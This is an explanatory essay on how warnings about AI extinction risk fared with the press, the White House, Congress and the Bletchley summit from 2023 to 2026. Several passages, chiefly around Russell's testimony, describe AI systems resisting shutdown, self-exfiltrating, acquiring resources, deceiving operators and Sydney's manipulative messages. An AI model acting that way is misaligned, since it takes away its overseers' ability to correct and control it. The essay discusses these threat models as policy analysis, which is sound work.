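The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March and became public about a week later. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. It made much of its case by asking four questions: should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, should they automate away all the jobs, should they develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and should they risk losing control of civilisation?

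Readers could worry about propaganda and jobs without believing anything about superintelligence, which widened the letter's appeal. But even this long version of the warning did not explain how anyone would lose control. It asked for more "aligned" systems, meaning ones that do what people want, without describing how a system comes to pursue other goals, which is the step listeners most often lack.

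According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI charities. The other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. The institute hoped that companies would use the six months to agree on how to proceed more safely, and thought six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. It suggested using the amount of computation in a training run to decide which systems were "more powerful than GPT-4". It cited the biologists who halted some genetic experiments in the 1970s as a precedent.

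More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when the news broke, and more than 30,000 eventually did. Fortune (2023) began its report with Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, neither of whom is an AI researcher. The letter leaked before its planned release, and pranksters added false names, including that of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who disagreed with the letter's premise.

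The letter made a specific request, which people could then reject. Sam Altman of OpenAI said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. No company paused, and a year later the institute observed that the companies had instead made vast investments in training even larger systems.

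### Twenty-two words

Altman, Gates and Yudkowsky all signed the statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May. It consists almost entirely of the claim that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree to it than to a letter. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told *The New York Times* the statement was kept short to unite experts who might differ on specifics. According to the launch announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the statement was also meant to bring the risk into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme.

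Hendrycks also described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. His description provides some of the missing evidence for the fear-of-ridicule explanation, since it points to people who worried but kept quiet in public. It doesn't establish why they kept quiet, and an executive has commercial reasons not to call his own product a threat to humanity.

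The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, more than a hundred professors of AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and LeCun. Nobody senior from Meta signed. To attract such broad support, the statement had to leave out specifics. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the statement did not name the risks, specify how severe they were, propose a remedy or make anyone responsible for one.

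The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with "Top AI Scientists", but news headlines emphasized business leaders. *The New York Times* used "Industry Leaders", DW used "Top AI executives", and *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023), in *Fortune*, named only Altman. In 2014, *The Independent* also named Stephen Hawking in its headline but not the AI researcher. If suspicion of the messenger is a serious obstacle, these headlines made it worse by giving the least space to the signatories with the least commercial interest.

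### Laughter at the White House

On 30 March 2023 Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the first letter's signatories wanted. She replied that the letter raised challenges that the administration had already addressed in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* lists the Blueprint's five principles, which cover safe and effective systems, discrimination, privacy, explanations, and the option of dealing with a human. None directly concerns a system that resists being switched off. Because the letter had mixed loss of control with other arguments, Jean-Pierre could answer it without addressing that risk.

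Doocy then quoted an expert who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The American Presidency Project's transcript marks laughter, and Jean-Pierre also laughed and remarked on his delivery. Doocy asked, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She said that a comprehensive process was in place and that the administration took the matter very seriously. The transcript marks laughter three more times, once after Doocy repeated the phrase about everyone dying, and Jean-Pierre thanked him for the drama. The next reporter, who wanted to ask about Evan Gershkovich, an American journalist whom Russia had just arrested, apologised for raising "a little more serious topic".

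The laughter is weaker evidence of contempt for the idea than it seems, because Doocy had phrased his question as a deadpan understatement and the previous reporter had asked whether President Biden would attend a baseball game.

The expert Doocy quoted was Yudkowsky, and the quotation came from his article in *Time*, not from the letter, yet Jean-Pierre answered, "We have seen the letter." The Independent also confused the two and attributed the letter to Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky had written that everyone would die if somebody built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions. Doocy left out that condition. He next asked whether Biden feared that AI could become self-aware, although Yudkowsky had written in the same article that the danger does not depend on consciousness. In 2007 Yudkowsky had predicted that people who hear a conclusion without the steps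 leading to it will think the speaker crazy, and Doocy used the word "crazy."

The subject came up again on 30 May, when a reporter called Peter asked whether Biden agreed with experts who ranked the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war and pandemics. According to the transcript published by Rev (2023), Jean-Pierre did not say. She said that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them, and mentioned a letter "from Elon Musk and CEOs". Musk had signed the March letter but not the new statement. Rev's transcript marks no laughter in this exchange or elsewhere, so nobody can tell from it how the room reacted.

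In March the National Security Council had not answered Fox News's request for comment after more than 24 hours. But on 31 May its spokesman, John Kirby, answered a question about the statement at a press briefing, saying "we're taking this extremely seriously." The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), marks laughter elsewhere in the session but not at his answer. On 1 June Biden told graduating air force cadets that some scientists were very worried AI could overtake human thinking. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wrote that his government was looking very carefully at the statement.

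The wording probably helped. Governments already have departments for pandemics and nuclear weapons, and a comparison with them is hard to joke about. But by May, Hinton had also left Google so that he could speak freely, the White House had received the heads of several AI companies, and the reporters asked the question seriously. The answers had not become much more specific. Jean-Pierre had said "very seriously" in March, and Kirby spoke of promise and peril without mentioning extinction. Officials no longer laughed at the question, but neither of them showed that they could restate the argument.

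### Whether the warnings distract from present harms

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models the institute had cited, answered the March letter within days. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it. But they objected that the letter steered discussion towards imaginary digital minds and away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data, producing a flood of synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. After the May statement, critics including Human Rights Watch said scientists should concentrate on known risks instead of distracting people with speculative ones.

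Both organisations denied that people had to choose between risks. The Future of Life Institute listed discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs among the harms that concerned it, and Hendrycks said that societies could manage several risks at once. These denials do not settle the matter, because the critics were making a testable claim about how audiences react.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants how concerned they were about various risks.

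The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not change concern about immediate harms, which should have fallen if the critics were right. People in every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against one version of the objection, that ordinary people can only worry so much, so worrying about extinction makes them worry less about other harms. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because a parliamentary committee has limited days for hearings and a research funder has limited money, even if readers' worry can grow. Gebru and her colleagues were concerned with what regulators would do, which Hoes and Gilardi did not study. Hoes and Gilardi also measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines, and months of news coverage may have a different effect.

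### Whether the company heads were advertising

The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) also asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. A company that says its technology might end humanity is also saying the technology is immensely powerful, which may impress investors. Gebru complained of hearing about the danger from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies".

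Critics also suspected that company heads wanted to shape regulation. Large firms can afford lawyers and safety tests that would ruin a small competitor, and rules about future superintelligence might not cover products already on sale. DW reported that Altman often called for regulation but had threatened to pull out of Europe over the rules the European Union was drafting, before partly withdrawing the threat. His threat is consistent with the critics' suspicion, although someone who sincerely wanted regulation could also dislike a particular law.

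The argument that signatories acted from self-interest is in some ways stronger for the March letter. The pause it requested would have applied to the leading AI companies, and some of the businessmen who signed were competitors who were behind. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, a smaller competitor, and Musk had registered a new AI company on 9 March, less than two weeks before the letter's date.

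Most of the signatories, however, had no AI company to promote. Computer scientists such as Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto and Phillip Isola of MIT signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as did the philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Railton. Hinton gave up a job at Google. The argument is also older than the AI companies, so they cannot have invented it as marketing. Norbert Wiener made much of the same argument in 1960, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the year before OpenAI was founded.

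The professors' signatures do not show why Altman signed. He may have been sincere, calculating, or both, since a company can profit from a warning that its head believes. Academics also have something to gain, because they compete for grants and attention. And a list of signatures includes only the people who agreed. The significance of a hundred AI professors signing depends on how many thousands there are, and how many of those saw the text and decided not to sign.

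### What a survey of 111 experts found

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) records estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe ranging from 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to below 1%, by LeCun. To find out what lay behind such differences, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, and 111 answered. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth did research on AI safety.

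Of Field's respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (78% in his abstract), but he found two clusters of opinion among them. One group regards AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group regards advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expects it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. This division follows the old dispute between Wiener and Arthur Samuel over whether a machine has any purposes except its owner's.

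Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. Like Bostrom's paper-clip maker, a machine built to cure diseases would have a reason to avoid being switched off. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (Field's abstract wrongly gives the 21% as the share who had heard of it.)

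People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% thought people could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, inferential distance is a problem even within the profession.

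His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowledge accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The direction of cause is also unclear, because people who are already worried go into safety research and learn its vocabulary there. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and only about 23 knew the term, so those ten could account for much of the pattern. People can also accept the idea without knowing the term. Half of the respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation would emerge in advanced AI, more than twice the share who knew the name for the theory behind it.

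Field's best test was a small experiment in which he gave each respondent one of four passages at random and compared their opinions before and after. One passage was Russell's explanation of why a machine might pursue the wrong goal, two were other warnings, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, as the sceptics' explanation predicts. However, only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, and the reading took less than five minutes. An experiment this small could detect only a very large effect.

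### How the question changes the answer

Larger surveys seem to contradict each other. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet *Nature* reported in April 2026 that only about 3% of AI scientists named extinction as their top worry.

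| Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (Field) | 77% agreed |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated (Field) | 43% agreed |
| Chance of an outcome as bad as extinction (AI Impacts) | 38% to 51% said at least 10% |
| Top worry about AI (*Nature*) | about 3% named extinction |

All four results could come from the same people. Imagine a researcher who thinks AI will almost certainly fill the internet with lies and has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. She agrees that her colleagues should be concerned, and AI Impacts would count her among those who give extinction at least a 10% chance. If asked for her top worry, she may well name the lies. That question allows one answer per person, so a danger that everybody ranks second scores zero. The 3% suggests that few researchers would put extinction first,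 but it doesn't mean that the other 97% dismiss it.

Agreeing that researchers should be concerned commits a person to little. The first two shares in the table add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of Field's respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. These views are consistent, because a person can think that activists exaggerate a danger and still want somebody to work on it.

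The experts' probability estimates are no more reliable. AI Impacts asked one group for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked another group for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine, and many of these experts probably had not worked out a figure beforehand. The surveys also leave out people who did not reply, who were about 85% of those AI Impacts contacted and 90% of those Field contacted.

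The May statement resembles the least demanding of these questions. A researcher could sign it in good conscience whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 90%. Its signatures are good evidence that many experts want governments to take the danger seriously, but not that they agree on how likely extinction is.

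## Scientists and company heads before the US Congress, 2023 to spring 2026

Reporters who asked the White House about extinction in 2023 got answers of a few sentences. Congressional hearings last for hours and members ask their own questions, so the transcripts show much better what politicians made of the warning. They still need careful reading, because staff help prepare many of the questions and a senator with seven minutes may understand a danger but choose to ask about something else.

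### "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs"

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, Sam Altman testified to the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, who oversaw privacy at IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI.

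The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records that Blumenthal raised jobs and then quoted Altman's earlier statement that the development of superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal went on, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he called his own biggest long-term nightmare. He asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was, and whether he shared that concern.

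The line the senator took to be about jobs comes from a blog post Altman wrote in February 2015, and it was about the threat superhuman machines pose to human survival. In the next sentence of the post, Altman wrote that some other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but were unlikely to destroy every human being, whereas superhuman machines could. At the hearing he did not correct the senator or describe a nightmare. He said that he expected a significant effect on jobs but could not predict it, and that he thought the jobs of the future would be better. He described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Montgomery then spoke about IBM's training courses.

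Marcus also talked about jobs, but he ended by objecting that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". When Blumenthal invited him to respond, Altman said he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", and added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He still had not mentioned extinction or loss of control when Blumenthal thanked him and gave the floor to the next senator.

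Blumenthal probably knew that Altman had another danger in mind, since mass unemployment would not end humanity's existence, and steered towards one his constituents would recognise. He had already called job losses "perhaps the biggest nightmare" in his opening statement, and he read the quotation aloud while returning to that topic. He had also talked to Altman in private. Near the end of the hearing he mentioned those talks and said that the danger from more capable systems "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate".

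Marcus gave Altman a second chance to explain the threat, but Altman's answer was so general that it could have been about unemployment. A chief executive has obvious reasons not to tell a public hearing that his company's future products might kill everyone, though two weeks later Altman signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

### "Did I miss anything?"

Most members saw AI as a chance to avoid repeating their mistakes with social media. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked who would pay Garth Brooks if a program imitated his songs. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota had asked ChatGPT where voters should go if there were long lines at a polling place, and it had made up an address. These were sensible concerns about products already on sale, and Congress had laws and committees to deal with them.

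A few members of Congress came closer to the scientists' warning. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power stations, which require a licence to build in America. Altman and Marcus agreed that an agency should license powerful AI systems. Altman told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that he wanted licences for future systems approaching general intelligence, not for current ones, and she agreed that the future systems could do major harm.

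John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was the only senator to talk about AI killing everyone. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it to "kill all of us". He then asked for two or three remedies in plain English. Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits and safety tests, including a test of whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild".

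That test concerns loss of control, since a model that self-exfiltrates copies itself out of the company's computers without permission. But Kennedy had asked about berserk people, and Altman didn't explain why a model might try to escape without such a person behind it. Kennedy asked him to send the details, then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules and whether he made a lot of money. Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of inferential distance fits this exchange well, because Altman skipped the steps between a person who misuses AI and a system that acts on its own, and Kennedy had no obvious way to fill them in.

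Marcus said late in the hearing that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought it appropriate to have spent most of the time on current risks, but said Congress should also discuss more capable systems. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, spoke next and read out a list of harms he had been keeping: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He asked, "Did I miss anything?" His list did not include the long-term risk or the more capable systems that Marcus and Altman had raised minutes earlier.

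Senator Josh Hawley then asked about the Future of Life Institute's letter, describing it as a call to halt all further AI development for six months. Marcus, who had signed it, corrected him, saying it applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. Afterwards, his office's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023) gave election integrity and company liability as Hawley's main concerns.

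### How Stuart Russell explained the control problem

The subcommittee heard a much fuller explanation on 25 July 2023, from Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Blumenthal's opening remarks had changed a good deal in ten weeks. In Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he describes an AI system "in effect programmed to resist any turning off", and says that such dangers could come from mistakes, without malign intention. "In effect" was a useful qualification, because the scientists worry about systems that resist being turned off although nobody programmed them to. He also mentioned extinction, but went on to call lost jobs potentially one of the worst nightmares.

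Russell's written testimony, which his research centre published in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), supplies the steps that Altman had left out. It starts with the definition AI researchers use, which measures a machine's intelligence by how well its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. People provide the objectives, such as checkmate for a chess program or a destination for a navigation app, and the machine works out how to achieve them. A more intelligent machine is therefore better at achieving whatever objective it has, including a wrong one.

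Like Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, this one leaves out consciousness, which often confuses discussions of the subject. In May Blumenthal had asked Marcus how soon self-aware AI would arrive, and in the same question mentioned AI that teaches itself. Marcus had to separate the two, saying he had no idea about self-awareness but thought much greater self-improvement might come in two years or in twenty.

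Russell addressed the same confusion in a footnote in the Senate's copy of his testimony, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*. He wrote that "competence is the problem", but that films such as *The Terminator* make people think the main worry is a machine that unexpectedly becomes conscious. Similarly, a better chess program does not need feelings to beat someone, and proving that it has none would not help the loser.

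This is a good comparison because most people already accept it. But a chess program cannot do anything away from the board, and its opponent can get up and leave. Russell therefore also had to show that AI can act in the world, and he pointed out that AI systems could already send email, buy goods and services, and hire people to carry out tasks.

Russell then explained why chatbots are harder to control than chess programs. Engineers train them by making quintillions of small adjustments to a network until it imitates human writing, and nobody understands how the resulting network works. People write for a purpose, such as selling something or winning an election, so a system that imitates them may acquire similar goals. Russell gave the example of Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, which told a *New York Times* journalist at length that it loved him and that he didn't love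 his wife. The conversation does not establish that Sydney had a goal, since it may only have been producing a likely continuation of a romantic dialogue. Russell claimed only that such systems may have goals, and that nobody could find out what they were.

Russell only then raised the control problem, which is how people can keep power forever over machines more powerful than themselves. He compared the most obvious way to fail to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. A sufficiently intelligent system with a badly specified objective could resist interference and acquire resources, like Bostrom's paper-clip maker, and Russell warned that it might also deceive people.

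Russell doubted that larger language models alone would lead to general intelligence and listed several breakthroughs that were still missing. To explain why he was worried anyway, he told a story about Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine" in a speech in September 1933. The next morning, Leo Szilard read about the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

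Russell's spoken opening statement lasted only a few minutes, so he left much of this out. He omitted the definition and the chess comparison, and he mentioned the "King Midas problem" without telling the story. He kept Turing's warning of 1951 and a new version of the joke from his 2014 newspaper article. In the joke, aliens had emailed to say they were coming, and humanity had replied that it was out of the office. Now humanity was back and had read the email. The joke conveys urgency very well, but a listener who had not read the written testimony would still not know why the machines might be dangerous.

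Russell also sounded more certain in speech than in writing. He told the subcommittee that social media algorithms had learned to manipulate their users to get more clicks. In writing, he based this claim on theory and simulations, and said that the companies' secrecy had prevented large experiments.

### The questions that followed

Blumenthal, or someone on his behalf, had read the testimony. He repeated the story about Rutherford, which Russell had not told aloud, and said that the email from the aliens was a siren. Then he asked all three witnesses about threats to the 2024 election, explaining that there was "nothing better than an election to focus the attention of Congress". He had just restated the warning, so this time a failure to understand it can hardly explain the change of subject. He was choosing the part of the warning that he thought his colleagues would act on.

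The witnesses went along with him. Russell said a system could study everything a person had ever posted, write disinformation tailored to that person, and do the same for a million people before lunch. His answer was clear and specific, but it was not about keeping control of superhuman machines.

Hawley asked who owned the companies and got Amodei to confirm that Google owned roughly 10% of Anthropic. He concluded that "control of this technology by just a handful of companies" and governments was a huge problem. Russell had used *control* to mean people's power over machines, whereas Hawley meant companies' power over people. A senator could agree with everything Russell said and leave the hearing more worried about control, yet still not have understood his argument. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley,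 2023) lists the topics Hawley had raised as the role of the big technology companies, supply chains and work that might move abroad.

Amodei also played down the most distant danger. His written testimony covered systems that might threaten humanity, but he used his opening statement to warn that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out large biological attacks. That danger involves human attackers and a kind of weapon that governments already try to control, so it takes fewer steps to explain.

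The hearing went beyond these first exchanges. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) praised both members and witnesses for their "substantive discussion of existential risks". The center campaigned for AI regulation, so it had reason to encourage senators who raised these risks, but it would have had little to praise if they had all discussed only elections and ownership.

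### The race with China

In the 2023 hearings, members and witnesses cited competition with China when arguing about how to regulate AI. Graham told Altman that an international body would never get AI right unless it did something about China, and Altman agreed that any controls needed global effect. Asked later about the dangers of a new agency, Altman said it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress".

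By 8 May 2025, when Altman testified to the Senate commerce committee, that danger had become the main subject. President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model nearly as good as the best American ones. The committee called its hearing "Winning the AI Race". Its chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, described a choice between America's tradition of entrepreneurial freedom and the "command and control policies of Europe".

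In 2023 Altman had wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences for powerful systems. He now said that requiring developers to get approval before releasing their systems would be "disastrous". He accepted that some policy was good, but had become more afraid that it would go too far. The committee and its four witnesses, all company executives, discussed electricity, building permits and chip exports, and hardly mentioned catastrophic risks. Tim Sheehy of Montana joked about the Terminator, then asked each witness to say in five words or fewer what the government should do to win the race. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, began his answer by calling for more electricians.

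The argument about China is that if America slows down and China does not, China will build the most powerful systems first, and America will face the same danger with less influence over it. Vernor Vinge made a similar argument in 1993. A senator who has understood every step of Russell's testimony could accept this argument without rejecting the scientists' warning.

The weakness in the argument for racing China is its assumption that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to control it. If Russell is right that nobody knows how, winning the race offers no protection. Restraint by one country alone would not offer much either, which is why Graham could start from the same fact about China in 2023 and argue for controls that China would also have to accept. That fact can be used to argue for either a race or a treaty. The subject of the May 2025 hearing left little room for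 the scientists, so nobody had to refute them.

Altman's change of position also made the warning easier to discount. He may have sincerely changed his mind, and he said he had learned more about how the world works. But a senator who had heard him ask for licences in 2023 could reasonably conclude that he had not been very frightened then.

A hearing seven weeks later went differently, although the House committee that held it exists to examine competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, opened with a clip from *The Matrix*, a film in which machines have enslaved humanity, but some of the later questions were well informed. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that automate AI research, which leads to recursive self-improvement. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether any country, including the United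 States, might lose control of its own system and leave the world to deal with it.

Tokuda's question shows that discussing China need not displace the warning. She treated loss of control as a danger both countries shared, which is the assumption behind any treaty. The two hearings were too close together for Congress as a whole to have learned much between them. Different committees held them, invited different witnesses and asked for different things.

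### A bill that names superintelligence

Blumenthal and Hawley offer better evidence of learning, because they worked on the subject for more than two years. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the largest systems would have to take part before releasing those systems or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would look for dangers including loss of control and systems that deceive their operators.

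The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can pursue broad objectives by itself for long periods, match or exceed people in most areas, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. This requires less ability than the usual definition, but it includes self-modification and loss of control, neither of which was on Hawley's list in 2023. Staff no doubt drafted the wording, and senators can sponsor text they could not explain. Even so, Blumenthal, who had suggested that Altman meant the effect on jobs, was now sponsoring a bill about the danger Altman had described in 2015.

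Interest had also spread beyond the committees that deal with technology. On 16 April 2026 House members raised a wide range of worries about AI at a roundtable, and that spring the Senate health committee, which also covers education and labour, held a hearing on catastrophic risk. All this came before the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo testified and Geoffrey Hinton briefed members in the autumn. Campaigners were also briefing lawmakers in private, so witnesses were not solely responsible for the interest.

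Better understanding did not produce a federal law on superhuman AI. By spring 2026 Congress had not passed Blumenthal and Hawley's bill. It had passed a law on a different AI harm, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. The victims of that crime could be identified and could speak for themselves, and hardly anyone defended publishing such images. Superintelligence had no victims yet, and any limit on it would restrain some of the country's richest companies.

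Congress also came close to stopping the states from acting. In May 2025 the House voted to bar them from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1, but senators had many reasons, including protecting children and musicians. That September California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, which shows that a legislature can act on the warning before there are visible victims.

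Members of Congress who agreed about the danger sometimes disagreed about how to address it. In May 2023 Graham wanted a licensing agency, while Hawley objected that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and preferred to let people sue. Blumenthal warned that companies would outmanoeuvre an agency without scientific experts. He and Hawley did not agree on their testing programme until 2025, and they then depended on Senate leaders to give it a vote. Hawley had complained about those leaders at the July 2023 hearing, saying that in his time in the Senate he had heard a lot of talk about doing something about the big technology companies but had seen "absolutely zero movement" to bring serious legislation to the floor.

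## The Bletchley summit and the International AI Safety Report

A scientist who testifies to Congress has a few minutes to speak, and any senator can quote another expert who disagrees. Governments can avoid this by asking many scientists for one joint assessment, as they have done for climate change since 1988. An international summit in England in November 2023 led to an attempt to do the same for AI.

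In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) recounts that he afterwards referred to the threat of "superintelligent" AI. In June Sunak announced a summit on AI safety, which he later held at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes during the Second World War.

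On 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They declared that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the causes, and added that nobody fully understood what such models could do.

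In March of that year, the White House press secretary answered a question about the same danger by citing a list of principles that didn't cover it. Eight months later, the US government signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged the danger. But the declaration doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, or explain how a model might come to depart from human intent. The countries said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where the obvious danger is a human attacker. They promised to study the risks together and encouraged companies to be open about their plans, but no country agreed to limit anything. They also left "catastrophic" undefined, so each government could interpret for itself what risk it had acknowledged.

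### "Is that not existential for him?"

Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, gave a speech that day at the American embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) said that people called AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons "existential" because they could endanger the existence of humanity. She described an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and democracy. She argued that AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

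The journalist Angus Colwell, in *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI*, called the speech 14 minutes of waffle. But Harris correctly gave the narrow meaning of "existential" before widening it. Unlike Senator Blumenthal, who had turned Altman's line about human survival into one about jobs, she changed the subject openly, explaining that the other harms were already happening to people.

If "existential" covers both the young father's imprisonment and human extinction, scientists lose the word that marked the difference between them. A court can free the father and compensate him, but nobody can reverse an extinction. Harris's two examples of threats to humanity both involved people using AI as a weapon. She left out loss of control, which her own government acknowledged at Bletchley the same day.

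### Who writes the report

The British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair the new assessment, according to its notice about the project, *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to the advisers, to companies and charities, and to a panel of experts nominated by governments. Staff from a British government institute and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, run the process.

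The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules that give Bengio the final decision on the wording. Panel members who still disagree can have their views printed in a footnote or appendix. The writers must say where experts agree, explain where and why they don't, and make no policy recommendations. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent critic of claims about superintelligence.

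In its February 2024 press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the British government said that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had helped to inspire these rules. Both bodies review existing research rather than doing their own, and rely on experts from many countries. The IPCC, however, belongs to the United Nations, and its original task included identifying elements for a possible climate treaty, as *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025) records. Governments also approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which is slow but makes the summary awkward for a minister to reject later. Governments only advise Bengio, through their nominees, so he can publish faster and more freely, but they can also ignore him more easily.

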